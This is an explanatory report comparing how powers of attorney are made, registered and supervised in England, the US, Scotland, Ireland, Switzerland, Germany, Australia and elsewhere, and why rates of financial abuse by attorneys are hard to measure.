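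The arrangement depends on the lawyer hearing about the principal's decline, and on the family knowing which lawyer to call twenty years later. It also depends on nobody else having a photocopy, because a bank could accept it. Whitton points out that some principals never tell the attorney about the document. When the lawyer calls, the attorney may be unwilling to serve, or may be willing but not know what the principal wanted.

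Florida went further and stopped people from making new springing powers. The Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2011) describes how a committee of lawyers, including some who represented banks and title insurers, revised the model act for the state. Under the resulting law, a power signed on or after 1 October 2011 is "ineffective" if it is set to begin on a future date or when a future event occurs. The law preserves older springing powers and exempts military powers that begin when the principal is deployed.

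Florida's ban on springing powers spares banks and doctors disputes over whether a power has taken effect, but it is hard on people who do not know about it. The law does not convert a forbidden springing power into an immediate one. A Floridian who copies a springing form from an old book therefore has no working power, and may discover this only after losing the capacity to sign another. The same may be true of a retiree who brings a new springing power from Michigan, because Florida applies its own law on effectiveness to any power used there.

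In England, the donor chooses on the form for a property and financial LPA whether her attorneys can use it as soon as the OPG has registered it or only when she lacks capacity. If she chooses the first option, they still need her permission while she has capacity. According to the form, the second option can make the LPA much less useful, because organisations may ask for proof of incapacity each time the attorneys try to use it. Capacity in English law also depends on the particular decision. A donor may be unable to decide whether to sell her house but able to withdraw £50, so one letter about her capacity may not establish what her attorneys can do.

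### Protection or delay

Whitton sees a "fundamental irony" in springing powers. The principal withholds authority while she can still read her statements and dismiss a dishonest attorney, then hands it over when she can do neither. Whitton argues that if she does not trust the attorney with the money now, she should choose somebody else. NCCUSL took the same view when it made powers effective immediately by default.

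This argument is persuasive about theft, since a springing power gives no protection once it takes effect. It is less persuasive about privacy, which NCCUSL thinks is the most likely reason people choose springing powers. A mother may trust her son completely to pay for a nursing home and still not want him to know what she spends at 68. If she never loses capacity, he never gets access. If only immediate powers were available, some people would also sign nothing and risk a guardianship later.

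Immediate and springing powers differ most in the months when the principal is losing capacity but nobody has certified it. She has stopped checking her statements, so a dishonest son with an immediate power can steal from her unnoticed. A springing power would delay him, at least if the bank insisted on a letter certifying her incapacity. It would also delay an honest son, and her mortgage and insurance might go unpaid. Without a reliable count of abuse, nobody can show which harm is greater. If most attorneys are honest, the delay will hurt more families than it protects.

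An immediate power also helps when the owner has not lost capacity but has broken a hip, say, or is abroad when her house sale completes. It spares her a formal finding that she can no longer manage, which some people find humiliating. Whitton considers the chance to share decisions the best reason for choosing an immediate power. A mother can let her son pay the household bills for a year, review how he did it, and appoint her daughter instead if she is unhappy with the result. With a springing power, the son may not start handling her money until she can no longer check his work.

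## England's move from enduring to lasting powers, 1985 to 2007

England and Wales adopted durable powers some thirty years after Virginia, with a registration requirement that most American statutes lacked. An attorney could act as soon as the donor signed, but had to register the document with the Court of Protection once the donor began to lose mental capacity. The reformers wanted relatives and a court to take notice around the time the donor could no longer supervise the attorney. The weakness of the scheme, which lasted until 2007, was that it relied on the attorney to start the registration.

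### The 1983 proposal and the 1985 Act

The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, proposed enduring powers of attorney in a 1983 report called *The Incapacitated Principal*. At the time, a family whose relative had lost capacity had to ask the court for a receiver, the forerunner of today's deputy. The Commission wanted a simpler arrangement that still protected the donor. In its 1993 consultation paper, *Mentally Incapacitated Adults and Decision Making: A New Jurisdiction*, it explained that registration had served two purposes. It came with a duty to notify relatives, and it confirmed the attorney's authority to the attorney and to third parties.

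The 1983 report rejected compulsory accounts. Geoff Hoon, a junior minister, said in a written answer in Hansard (1998), the official record of Parliament, that its reasons were the burden on the attorney and the expense to the donor's estate.

Parliament adopted the scheme in the *Enduring Powers of Attorney Act 1985*, which came into force in March 1986. An enduring power of attorney (EPA) worked like this:

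1. The donor and the attorney each signed a standard form in front of a witness. The donor stated that she had read the explanatory notes, or had heard them read, and wanted the power to outlast her capacity. The attorney stated that he understood his duty to register. No doctor, lawyer or official had to speak to her.
2. The attorney could use the power at once, unless the document set a later start.
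3. When he had reason to believe that she was losing capacity, he had to notify her and certain relatives, then apply to the court for registration.
4. Once she had lost capacity, the Act suspended his authority until the court registered the power. If he had applied, he could meanwhile maintain her, prevent loss to her estate and meet some needs of his own or of other people.
5. Registration restored his authority, and she could no longer revoke the power without the court's confirmation.

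The attorney could also use the donor's money to meet his own needs if she might have been expected to provide for them. He could make the same modest customary gifts as an attorney under an LPA can today.

In the leading case, *Re K, Re F* (1988), the court held that a donor could make a valid enduring power of attorney (EPA) even if she could no longer manage her own affairs. She had to understand that the attorney would take complete authority, that he could do anything with her property that she could have done, that the power would continue if she became incapable, and that she could not then revoke it without the court. A donor could therefore sign an EPA and, on the same day, have her attorney start registering it on the ground of her incapacity. The Law Commission thought that the simple form partly explained the low threshold. Donors could restrict the attorney's powers, but 98.4%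 of the EPAs submitted for registration covered all the donor's property and affairs.

### How an attorney could avoid scrutiny

Suppose Edith signed an EPA in 1992 naming her son Colin, and her bank took a copy. By 1997 she has dementia. Colin should stop using the power, write to his sisters and apply to the court. If he does none of these things, the bank still has a document that was valid when it first saw it, and Colin goes on withdrawing £800 a month.

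If the bank does not know about Edith's dementia, she will probably bear the loss, because the 1985 Act applied the 1971 Act's reliance rule to suspended powers.

Colin's sisters would get no formal notice unless he sent it, and the court would not learn of the power unless he applied to register it or somebody complained. The criminal law did not help much either. An attorney who made a false statement in an application for registration committed an offence, but Colin had not applied. The Law Commission noted that the Act imposed duties on attorneys but had no specific provision on liability for breaking them.

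An attorney who failed to register was not necessarily dishonest. A son who saw his mother every week might not notice when she stopped coping, and might have signed the form ten years earlier. Attorneys who did register faced little further scrutiny. Hoon told Parliament that the Act required no routine checks on an attorney's dealings, although the court could call for accounts when it registered the power, or later if it had reason to inquire.

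### Second thoughts in the 1990s

The Lord Chancellor's Department commissioned a study of EPAs from Stephen Cretney and three colleagues, who reported in 1991. They found "no clear indication of what registration is designed to achieve", and thought a doctor's certificate at signing would protect donors better. Many EPAs also had technical defects that prevented registration, so the court had to appoint a receiver after all. Solicitors drafted most EPAs, but it was not always clear whether they acted for the donor or the attorney, and some did not see the donor before she signed.

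The Law Commission largely accepted these criticisms in 1993. Many people had told it that registration burdened conscientious attorneys, while dishonest ones could go on using the document without registering it. It also disliked a system that could treat a donor as wholly incapable after registration, when she might still be able to make some decisions.

The Commission therefore provisionally proposed to abolish registration and apply the safeguards at signing. A solicitor and a doctor would both certify that the donor appeared to understand the power. The donor would name at least two people to receive a copy, and the attorney could not act until they had acknowledged receiving it. The Commission also asked whether donors should have to choose the attorney's powers from a list, with separate entries for spending income, spending capital and selling the home.

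The Commission's argument was convincing against registration at the onset of incapacity, but less so against registration before any use. If every bank knows that an unregistered document gives no authority, a dishonest attorney gains nothing by avoiding the registry. Parliament eventually required registration before use, and kept a check at signing as well.

The Law Commission published its final report, *Mental incapacity*, in March 1995. It recommended replacing the enduring power of attorney with a "continuing power of attorney" that could cover health and personal care as well as money. In *LPAs*, an article for solicitors, Stanyer adds that the report called for much stricter signing formalities, though she considers the earlier idea of using both a solicitor and a doctor too burdensome to be practical. More broadly, the report proposed a single statute with a code of practice and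 one court, according to *Mental incapacity implications of the Law Commission report*, which was written for psychiatrists.

The Ministry of Justice's *Memorandum to the Justice Select Committee* traces the push for the Mental Capacity Act 2005 to that report. Progress was slow, with another government consultation in 1997, proposals in 1999 and a draft Bill in 2003. The Act received Royal Assent in April 2005. In the talk *A gilded cage is a cage no less*, Lush (2015), the senior judge of the Court of Protection, called the date on the Act "misleading" because its ideas were those of the mid-1990s.

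### The 10 to 15% estimate

The best-known estimate of abuse under enduring powers of attorney (EPAs) comes from the judge Denzil Lush, who estimated that 10 to 15% of them involved financial abuse. He made the estimate while he was Master of the old Court of Protection, which registered EPAs and dealt with complaints about them. It seems to have been his judgment from that work rather than the result of a survey.

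Lush had seen far more of these cases than almost anyone else, so his opinion deserved attention, but his position could have skewed the estimate in either direction. After he publicly criticised powers of attorney in 2017, the law firm Wansbroughs objected in *Abuse of Power* (2017) that a judge hears about the attorneys who are accused and not the many who do the job well, which would inflate the estimate. But the court did not usually see unregistered EPAs, and an attorney who was stealing had good reason not to register, which would make the estimate too low. The estimate also depends on whether "abuse" includes keeping poor records or giving over-generous presents.

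Attorneys registered EPAs when the donor was already losing capacity, whereas the present register includes many healthy people whose attorneys have never touched their money. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the percentage to lasting powers today, which would imply between 1.1 and 1.6 million abused powers on the present register. The estimate is good evidence that an experienced judge thought abuse was common under the old system, but it cannot serve as a baseline for measuring abuse under the new one.

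### The design of the lasting power

The LPA replaced the EPA for new donors on 1 October 2007. David Lammy, then a junior minister, had told MPs that donors would be able to appoint attorneys for either financial decisions or health and welfare decisions (Hansard, 2004). A donor who wants both must make two LPAs, on separate forms. Unlike a financial attorney, a health and welfare attorney can act only when the donor cannot make the decision.

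The 2005 Act also gave attorneys principles to follow. Lush (2005), in *The Mental Capacity Act and the new Court of Protection*, describes them as a flowchart. The attorney starts by presuming that the donor has capacity, and must then take all practicable steps to help her decide. If she still cannot, the attorney must consider whether something less restrictive would do before acting in her best interests.

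To act in the donor's "best interests", an attorney has to consider her past and present wishes, her beliefs and values, and the other factors that she would probably have considered, so his own view of what is sensible is not enough. If she has always paid for a gardener, a son acting as her attorney should not dismiss the gardener merely to preserve his own inheritance. Lush thought that the Act put autonomy ahead of protection, which helps explain why it did not place attorneys under continuing supervision.

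The Act kept the old limits on gifts almost unchanged, but left out the express permission for an attorney to meet his own or other people's needs with the donor's money. A husband acting under an EPA could rely on that permission to pay his own living costs from his wife's savings. Under an LPA, he needs to justify the payment by the terms of the document and her best interests, or ask the court to approve it.

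The Act moved registration from the court to the Public Guardian, who heads the OPG. The minister introducing the legislation said in Hansard's *Mental Capacity Bill* that the Public Guardian would work with the police and social services when someone suspected abuse. A new Court of Protection, which covers welfare as well as money, decides whether an LPA is valid, gives attorneys directions and can remove them.

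| | EPA, made from 1986 to 2007 | LPA, made since October 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Property and money | Property and money, or health and welfare |
| Independent check at signing | None beyond a witness | A certificate provider confirms that the donor understands the power and is not under pressure |
| First use | On signing, unless the document says otherwise | Only after registration |
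| Time of registration | When the donor is losing capacity | Any time after signing |
| Who applies | The attorney | The donor or an attorney |
| If nobody registers it | The attorney can use it lawfully until the donor loses capacity, and may get away with using it afterwards | It gives no authority |
| Who hears of the application | The donor and relatives listed in the Act | The donor, the attorneys and anyone she chose to name |
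| Revocation after registration | Needs the court's confirmation | The donor can revoke while she has capacity |
| Routine accounts to an official | None | None |

Enduring powers of attorney made before October 2007 remain valid. Attorneys must still register them when the donor begins to lose capacity, but now apply to the Office of the Public Guardian.

### What registration involves today

The donor or an attorney sends the signed LPA to the OPG, which checks the form and gives notice of the application. Anyone notified normally has three weeks to object, and the OPG must wait at least four weeks after giving notice before it registers the document. A factual objection, such as that the attorney is bankrupt, goes to the OPG. An objection that the attorney put pressure on the donor, or will not act in the donor's best interests, must go to the Court of Protection. If there is no valid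 objection and the form is in order, the OPG must register the LPA.

The check mostly covers paperwork. Staff look for missing pages or signatures, signatures made in the wrong order, and unworkable instructions, such as requiring attorneys to act both jointly and separately on the same decision. They don't interview each donor or investigate whether the attorney is honest, in debt or on good terms with the family. They also don't routinely look at what the attorney does afterwards. Miss Buckley's LPA passed this check three months before her house was sold, and her niece misused money from the sale.

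This limited check already takes a large operation. The Office of the Public Guardian received 1,589,500 applications in the year to March 2026, about 6,300 each working day, according to its *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026). Two years earlier it had received 1.37 million, according to the nursing journal article *Lasting power of attorney protecting donors from abuse*. Registration took an average of 45 working days, against a target of 40. Roughly 20 of the 45 days are the compulsory waiting period.

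At the end of March 2026 the register held 10,620,245 powers, both LPAs and EPAs. The number of donors is smaller, because many people make one LPA of each kind. The number of powers in use is also smaller, because many donors still run their own affairs and some may have died without anyone telling the OPG.

Vetting attorneys through even a one-hour interview for every application would take about 1.6 million hours a year, not counting the time needed to check their answers.

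### Whether abuse fell

Nobody has measured the rate of abuse in the same way before and after 2007. Lush's estimate covers only EPAs. In their 2017 report, *Financial Abuse of People Lacking Mental Capacity*, Dalley, Gilhooly and colleagues found no useful national statistics on how common such abuse was. They found that most of the OPG's investigations involved financial LPAs, but this does not show that LPAs are riskier than EPAs, because donors had by then been making only LPAs for almost ten years.

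Reports to the Office of the Public Guardian (OPG) are no better as a measure. People raised 17% more concerns in 2025 to 2026 than in the previous year, and the OPG attributes the growing demand for investigations partly to the number of LPAs on the register. More powers will produce more complaints even if attorneys behave no worse. The number of victims could also rise while the rate of abuse fell. For example, if the share of abused powers fell from 4% to 2% while the number in use rose from one million to five million, the number of victims would rise from 40,000 to 100,000.

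The reform very probably reduced one kind of abuse, the use of an unregistered power after the donor had lost capacity. A bank that checks for registration will reject an unregistered LPA. Registration also triggers a notice to the donor, which may expose a forged LPA if the donor is well enough to read it and the forger does not intercept it. These benefits follow from how the system works, but nobody has counted the thefts they prevented.

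The reform also made abuse easier to detect. If a neighbour raises concerns about an attorney, the OPG can find the LPA, identify him and ask for an explanation. If an attorney had not registered an EPA, there might be no official record of his appointment. The OPG's role also covers registered EPAs. Wrigleys, a law firm, describes one such case in *The “callous and calculating” Attorney who paid himself £117,000 is removed* (2015). An only son had charged his mother £400 a day for visiting her and acting as her attorney, and argued that a professional deputy would be a waste of time because her money was coming to him anyway. The OPG noticed signs of abuse, and the Court of Protection removed him.

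There is much less reason to think the reform restrained attorneys after registration. *Financial abuse, statutory provisions and the courts* (O'Sullivan, 2021) found shortcomings in both kinds of power, and Stanyer points out that nobody supervises an LPA until someone reports a suspicion. The LPA also lacked one advantage of the EPA. If Edith had made an LPA, Colin would have needed to register it before his first withdrawal, perhaps while she was still well. When she developed dementia five years later, he would have had no duty to tell his sisters or apply to anyone, and the bank would have kept accepting the registered document.

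## Registers of powers of attorney in other countries, from 2001

In England an attorney has no authority until the OPG registers the LPA, but no further official step is required when the donor loses capacity. Other countries require an official step at a different time, or not at all.

Suppose Anna signs a power of attorney in 2026 naming her son Peter, and develops dementia in 2031. In Scotland, an official must register the document before Peter first uses it, but need not review it again. In Switzerland, no official has to see it until 2031, when a public authority examines it and decides whether Peter is suitable. In Germany, Peter may use it without any official having read it, even if Anna has entered it in the national register. Most American states have no general register, although Peter would usually have to file the power in the land records if he sold land for Anna.

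### Scotland and Singapore

Scotland has required registration since April 2001, six years before the LPA. Under section 19 of the *Adults with Incapacity (Scotland) Act 2000*, someone holding a "continuing" power, the Scottish name for a durable financial power, has no authority until the Public Guardian registers it. For Anna and Peter it works like this:

1. Anna signs the document, and a lawyer or doctor certifies that she understands it.
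2. Anna, or more often her solicitor, sends it to the Public Guardian.
3. The Public Guardian checks that Peter is prepared to act, enters the details in the register and returns a copy with a certificate.
4. Peter can use the power at once, unless it tells him to wait until Anna is incapable.

The check in the third step is narrow, because Peter may be willing to act and still be dishonest or deep in debt. Anna can add a condition that the Public Guardian must not register the power until a stated event, such as her incapacity. That postpones the official's check to 2031, but it brings back the delay of a springing power.

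Scotland's register is public. Its purpose, according to the *Adults with Incapacity (Scotland) Act 2000 Explanatory Notes*, is to make information about the powers "openly available". Members of the public can request a search, according to the *Public register* page of the Office of the Public Guardian (Scotland). The register excludes general powers, which are not meant to continue after the person who granted them loses capacity. The office also investigates when it learns that an incapable adult's money seems to be at risk, according to its page *What we do*.

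The register's accuracy depends largely on the attorney. Section 22 requires him to report a change of address, the principal's death and anything else that ends the power. An attorney who is still withdrawing money from his dead mother's account has a reason not to report her death.

In 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report October 2025 Scotland* (2025), Scottish lawyers who had long pressed for reform complained that even the Act's basic principles are "often disregarded" after 25 years.

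Singapore's Mental Capacity Act, in force since 2010, follows the English model closely. A doctor or lawyer certifies the document, the principal submits it, now usually online, and Singapore's Office of the Public Guardian registers it after allowing time for objections. An unregistered power gives no authority. In practice the attorney starts acting only after the principal has lost capacity, so a bank will normally want a doctor's report as well. The bank, rather than the Public Guardian, therefore asks about Anna's condition in 2031.

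### Ireland's two stages

Until 2023, an Irish attorney registered an enduring power with a court office when the principal was losing capacity, and had to do so before taking over her affairs. On 26 April 2023 the Decision Support Service, a public body, took over all newly made powers and the process split in two:

1. Anna prepares the power, normally through the service's online portal. She needs a statement from a lawyer and another from a doctor or other health professional, and she has to notify certain people.
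2. The service examines the papers, considers any objections and registers the power. Peter still cannot use it.
3. In 2031 Peter notifies the service that Anna lacks capacity and supplies professional evidence. Anna and others receive notice and can object.
4. If the service accepts the notification, the power comes into force. Peter must then report to the service every year.

People with a legitimate interest can ask to search the register. Powers signed before the change stay under the old rules.

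The second stage addresses the gap that England left in 2007, because it stops Peter from quietly relying on a power registered years earlier. The drawback is that he cannot use the power at all while Anna has capacity. If she breaks her hip in 2028, she will need a separate, ordinary power to let him pay her bills.

The first stage has drawn most of the complaints. In July 2026 *The Irish Times* printed a letter, *A long and winding process* (2026), from readers who described their attempt to register and hoped to succeed before anyone needed to use the powers. A second letter the next day, *Registering power of attorney has become labyrinthine process*, objected that the portal requires knowledge a layperson doesn't have. That October Senator Gerard Craughwell, whose wife had died in August, called the process "extremely complex and quite expensive" (Murphy, 2026, *Bereaved senator Gerard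 Craughwell calls for reform of power of attorney process*).

The same newspaper also published opposing views. Its money column *Can I sidestep pesky and expensive legal bills* (2026) conceded that the rules are tighter than they would have been forty years ago, but "for good reason". A feature on the new system, *‘Getting around to it is the thing’* (2026), quoted someone whose friends had been "put to hell and back" because their parents had no power of attorney.

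Letters mostly come from people who have had trouble, so they cannot show how long a typical application takes. But delay is especially harmful here, because a woman who applies just after a diagnosis of early dementia may lose capacity before she finishes, and her family will then have to go to court. Anna also pays her lawyer in 2026 for a power she may never need.

### Approval in Quebec and Switzerland

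Quebec and Switzerland leave the main check until the principal has lost capacity, and make it much more searching.

Quebec's version, the "protection mandate", takes effect under the province's Civil Code only when the principal is incapable and a court has approved it, which is called homologation. Peter must obtain a medical assessment and a psychosocial one, which looks at how Anna lives and copes, and then apply to the court himself or through a notary. The process normally includes an interview with Anna. Once the court approves the mandate, the Public Curator, the province's guardianship agency, enters it in a register that anyone can search. An ordinary power of attorney that Anna has already given can continue during the proceedings unless the court revokes it, so her bills can still be paid.

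Swiss law has had a similar instrument, the advance care mandate, since 2013. Anna must write the whole document by hand, date it and sign it, or have it notarised. If she likes, the civil registry will record that it exists and where she keeps it. When the local adult protection authority learns that she has lost capacity, it asks the registry whether there is a mandate and then examines four things:

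- whether Anna made it validly;
- whether she really is incapable;
- whether Peter is suited to the task;
- whether she needs any further protection.

If Peter passes and accepts, the authority gives him a document setting out his powers. If Anna's interests are later in danger, it can order him to produce an inventory or regular accounts, or it can remove him.

Of the checks described so far, only the Swiss one directly assesses whether the attorney is suitable when he takes over. An English or Scottish official who registered the power in 2026 could not have known that Peter would be bankrupt by 2031. But the Swiss check puts every family through an official inquiry at a bad moment, including the large majority with an honest son.

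Neither system covers every attorney. If Anna also signed an ordinary power at her bank, and the bank does not know about her dementia, Peter can keep using that power without asking for approval. Attorneys avoided the registration rule for English enduring powers in much the same way.

### Germany's central register and American land records

The Federal Chamber of Notaries runs Germany's Central Register of Lasting Powers of Attorney, which records who the principal and attorney are and what the power broadly covers, but does not hold the document itself. The principal or their notary can make an entry for a small fee, and nobody checks whether the principal had capacity or whether the power is valid. An unregistered power has the same legal effect.

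The German register exists mainly to prevent unnecessary guardianships. If a hospital asks a court to appoint a guardian for a patient, the court searches the register and may not need to appoint anyone if it finds an attorney. Doctors treating a patient have also been able to search the register since 2023, but banks cannot, so they rely on the original document. Under the German Civil Code, an attorney who holds the original generally keeps his authority towards people who rely on it until he returns the document or a court declares it void. A German principal who wants to dismiss her attorney should therefore get the original back, whereas an English donor has to worry about copies that the attorney could still use.

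In most of the United States, officials see a power of attorney only if the attorney uses it for a land transaction. When an attorney signs a deed for the principal, the county office that keeps land records takes a copy of the power so that later buyers can trace the title. Staff check the form and the notary's certificate, and anyone can search the records. Texas gives the attorney 30 days after filing the deed to record the power, so the power may not appear in the records until after the sale. In California, a principal who revokes a recorded power over land must record the revocation at the same office for it to take effect. These rules do not apply to bank withdrawals. North Carolina was long an exception, because attorneys there had to register a durable power once the principal lost capacity.

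| Place | Who files, and when | What the official examines | Who may search | Effect of not filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland | Principal or her lawyer, usually soon after signing | The papers and the attorney's willingness | Anyone | No authority |
| Singapore | Principal, after signing | The form and certificate | Applicants to the Public Guardian | No authority |
| Ireland | Principal after signing, then attorney at incapacity | The papers first, evidence of incapacity later | People with a legitimate interest | No authority |
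| Quebec | Attorney, at incapacity | Validity and incapacity | Anyone, once a court approves | No authority under the mandate |
| Switzerland | Principal may record the location; the authority acts at incapacity | Validity, incapacity and the attorney's suitability | The adult protection authority | Recording is optional, but the mandate needs the authority's approval |
| Germany | Principal, if she wishes | Nothing of substance | Courts and treating doctors | None; the power is valid |
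| Most US states | Attorney, when dealing in land | The form and notary's certificate | Anyone | The power still works for other purposes |

### Australia's unfinished national register

Australian states and territories each have their own law on enduring powers. Tasmania makes registration compulsory, while several others require it only before an attorney can transfer land.

In May 2017 the Australian Law Reform Commission, in *Elder Abuse*, recommended a compulsory national online register. Reviews had disagreed about the idea for a decade, and Queensland's law reform body had rejected it in 2010 because a register "cannot necessarily detect fraud or abuse". The national commission said governments should agree on consistent laws and a single model document before building the register.

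The proposed registry would accept only one current document of each type. An attorney would have to notify the registry before first using the power, and the registry would then automatically message the principal and anyone she had chosen. For example, a daughter told that her brother had taken over their mother's accounts could object before the money was gone. The commission preferred notification to a compulsory capacity assessment, which would delay every honest attorney.

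The commission also preferred the English and Scottish systems to Ireland's system at the time, because it thought registration at signing gave two chances to check a document, once then and again when the powers came into force. But England has no second check, and Scotland has one only if the principal writes a condition into the power. Ireland's present system is much closer to what the commission described.

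Governments then took the commission's steps in reverse order. On 29 November 2019 the federal, state and territory attorneys-general decided to create the register, and the Australian Banking Association welcomed the decision the same day in *Mandatory national Power of Attorney register a win for older Australians* (2019). Public consultations followed in 2020 and 2021. In November 2021 the ministers asked for "alternative models", and they continued to note progress through 2022 and early 2023. By September 2023 the federal Attorney-General's Department was consulting again, in *Achieving Greater Consistency in Laws for Financial Enduring Powers of Attorney* (2023), on the step that the commission had put first, making the laws more consistent.

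Australia still has no national register in 2026. In March, governments released a ten-year plan on the abuse of older people. Its Easy Read version, *Our goals in the National Plan*, says governments will "keep working" on the laws about enduring powers. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *New national plan sets 10-year vision* (2026) reports that the Age Discrimination Commissioner, Robert Fitzgerald, welcomed the plan as a decisive step towards ending such abuse. In *New push for power of attorney law reform*, Austin reports that Fitzgerald, commenting on a separate survey about enduring powers, called nationally consistent legislation the first step towards reducing confusion.

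### The case for a register and the case against

A bank can use a register to check in minutes whether a power of attorney is genuine and whether a later document has replaced it, if people keep the register up to date. This would have helped Margaret, who revoked her nephew's power but forgot to tell two of her banks. A worried neighbour or a hospital can also use it to find out who the attorney is. Australian banks have campaigned for a register for years, and they would benefit from it themselves because they now have to judge unfamiliar forms from eight jurisdictions.

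Objections to registers include cost and privacy. In 2016, registering a power cost A$138.46 in Tasmania and A$136.30 in New South Wales, fees the Law Reform Commission considered relatively high. The Commission wanted low fees, access limited to what each user needs to know, and a log of every search.

Limiting access to the register would not remove the privacy problem within families. Purser, Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *Strengthening the Response to Elder Financial Abuse*, point out that a son who learns from the register that his mother has chosen his sister may press her to change her mind, or stop visiting. Some people might avoid the risk by not making a power of attorney. Others might switch to general powers, which the national register would not cover, and the Law Reform Commission accepted that this would need watching. A principal who forgot to register could find an otherwise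 sound document useless.

False reassurance is harder to prevent through the register's design. Registration does not prove that Anna had capacity when she signed, that Peter understands his duties, or even that the power still exists. Purser and colleagues cite *Trouton v Trouton*, a 2022 Queensland case in which the land registry had registered the enduring power and accepted a transfer signed by the attorney, although the principal's death had already ended his authority. The Law Reform Commission did not want registration to be conclusive and would have let tribunals cancel an entry. It would also have protected anyone who had relied on the register, much as English law does.

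Nobody has isolated the effect of a register on abuse. The Law Reform Commission wrote in 2017 that there was evidence from Britain and Ireland that registration had reduced fraud, but it gave no figures and cited an article on the use of powers of attorney in Scotland. It also admitted it could not quantify how often Australians abused enduring powers. In 2023, Purser and colleagues found no data showing whether a register would reduce abuse, increase it or make no difference.

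The best Australian survey, the national prevalence study of 2021, does not show whether compulsory registration reduces abuse. Just over half of the older people surveyed had an enduring power and 2.1% reported financial abuse, but none reported the misuse of an enduring power. The survey excluded people who had lost capacity, the group most exposed to that misuse. Researchers could compare Tasmania with Victoria, where registration is not compulsory. Counting complaints would not be enough, because a register also makes it easier to complain, so they would have to examine a random sample of attorneys' accounts in each state.

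## Counting abuse by attorneys, from 2004

The annual rate of abuse for powers of attorney is the number that attorneys misuse in a year divided by the number in use. No country has a sound figure for either. In 2004 a House of Commons committee pointed out that Britain lacked reliable data on the abuse of older people in general. Researchers there and elsewhere have since run several large surveys, but these measure many kinds of financial abuse, mostly among people who can still manage their own money. The judge Denzil Lush estimated that 10 to 15% of enduring powers were abused, but this was only his impression.

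### Two missing numbers

Even where a register exists, it doesn't show how many powers are in use. Suppose investigators in England and Wales confirmed 2,000 cases of abuse in a year. That would be about one case for every 5,300 of the 10.6 million registered powers, but one for every 500 powers in use if attorneys were using only a million of them.

The number of powers of attorney that are abused is even harder to find. Researchers usually measure abuse by asking people what has happened to them, but people with advanced dementia cannot take part in the interviews, and others may not know, for example, that a son is withdrawing an extra £300 a month.

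The Dawes Trust, which funded a British study of people lacking mental capacity, had asked about the prevalence and nature of financial abuse. Dalley and colleagues told the trust that a prevalence survey would not work. They knew of no list from which to sample such people, expected ethical problems in interviewing them, and doubted that researchers could apply one definition of abuse consistently when much of the evidence would be hearsay.

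One case in their report, told by a great-niece, is that of an elderly widower called K. In August 2011, while ill in hospital, he signed an LPA in favour of a woman first hired to sit with his wife. The great-niece says he was confused and believed he could not go home without signing. He moved to a care home early in 2012. Spending from his accounts, excluding regular bills, rose from £5,739 in 2010 to £86,189 in 2012. This is one side's account, but if it is right, K could easily have been missed by every count, because household surveys leave out care homes and the great-niece concluded, after sounding out the police through a friend, that they would not investigate.

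Researchers also have to decide what to count as abuse. Dalley and colleagues sort cases by whether the attorney gained excessively and whether he met the person's needs, using a grid adapted from a 2005 study of the OPG's predecessor. An attorney who takes his mother's money and leaves her without clothes is a plain case of fraud. The grid also has a box called "reward", for an attorney who looks after her well but helps himself to her money, and another for one who takes nothing but neglects her. A question about stolen money would pick up the fraud, but it might miss the "reward", because the mother may not regard it as theft, and it would miss the neglect.

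### Surveys of older people

Britain's figure of 0.7% comes from the *UK Study of Abuse and Neglect of Older People* (2007), by NatCen and King's College London. It is the share of respondents who reported financial abuse in the past year by a relative, close friend or care worker. Interviewers visited 2,111 people aged 66 and over in private households between March and September 2006, although some later accounts, including the Dawes report, date the survey to 2004. The 0.7% represents about 15 people, too few to sort reliably by type of abuser. The researchers left out care homes, hospitals and anyone whose mental capacity or health prevented an interview, and they expected their results to be too low.

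This survey's list of abusive acts, which Age UK's *Financial abuse evidence review* (2015) reprints, included having "taken or kept power of attorney" or tried to. The wording covers a nephew who pressed his aunt into signing, but does not clearly cover one whom she appointed freely and who then emptied her savings. She would have to report that as theft or fraud, and her answer would not show that he was her attorney.

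American surveys have produced higher figures. For the National Elder Mistreatment Study, published in 2010, researchers telephoned a representative sample of 5,777 people aged 60 and over. According to Dalley and colleagues, 5.2% reported financial abuse by a family member.

In New York State, Peterson, Burnes and colleagues (2014), in *Financial Exploitation of Older Adults*, surveyed 4,156 people aged 60 and over who lived in the community and were "cognitively intact". They asked about five things:

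- theft or misuse of money or property;
- pressure to give up property or rights;
- someone impersonating the person to obtain property or services;
- a member of the household not paying a fair share of expenses;
- being destitute and getting no help from family or friends.

In the survey, 2.7% had experienced at least one of these in the past year (between about 2.3% and 3.3%, allowing for the margin of error), and 4.7% had at some time. An earlier report on the same survey, from 2011, put financial exploitation at 4.2%, so a single set of interviews can yield quite different rates.

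The largest of the four surveys is the Australian Institute of Family Studies' *National Elder Abuse Prevalence Study*, published in 2021. Between February and May 2020, interviewers telephoned 7,000 people aged 65 and over and asked them whether someone they knew had done any of eight things in the past 12 months, including "misused a power of attorney". The response rate was only 15.5%. The 2.1% who reported financial abuse correspond to about 84,000 older Australians, with a range of 67,500 to 100,100. Among these victims, 42% had been pressured to give or lend money or property, 34% described something like theft, and 31% said someone had not paid an agreed share of household or care costs.

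None of the 7,000 randomly chosen people surveyed reported a misused power, so the true rate among people like them is unlikely to exceed 3 in 7,000, or about one in 2,300. Among the roughly half who had granted an enduring power, the upper limit is about one in 1,200. So people who can still manage a half-hour telephone interview very rarely notice their attorneys misusing a power. However, 6.6% of the victims, or about one in 700 of everyone surveyed, said that someone had made financial decisions for them without permission, and some of them may have been describing an attorney's conduct.

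The survey left out people who had lost capacity, and the Australian Institute of Family Studies cites an estimate that about 9% of Australians over 65 have dementia. Excluding even a group this small could greatly change the measured rate of abuse. If, hypothetically, 20% of those with dementia suffered financial abuse in a year, along with 2.1% of other Australians over 65, the overall rate would be 3.7%. Nobody knows the real figure for people with dementia.

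There is some evidence that the missing group is at higher risk. Peterson and colleagues found that people who needed help with at least one practical task of daily living were about 1.7 times as likely to report exploitation in the past year. The Australian report also cites a 2017 review that pooled surveys from many countries, in which about 10% of older people reported abuse of any kind when asked directly. The figure was 34% in studies that relied on carers, nurses and other third parties and included people with cognitive decline. But those informants were not a representative sample, and many were describing unusually dependent people, so tripling the survey rates would be wrong.

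The researchers used different questions, age limits and methods of interviewing, so the surveys don't show that older Americans are seven times as likely as older Britons to suffer financial abuse. The New York and Australian surveys count a grandson who stops paying his share of the rent as well as an attorney who sells the house. The rates are also old. The British interviews took place twenty years ago, and even the Australian ones date from the first months of the pandemic.

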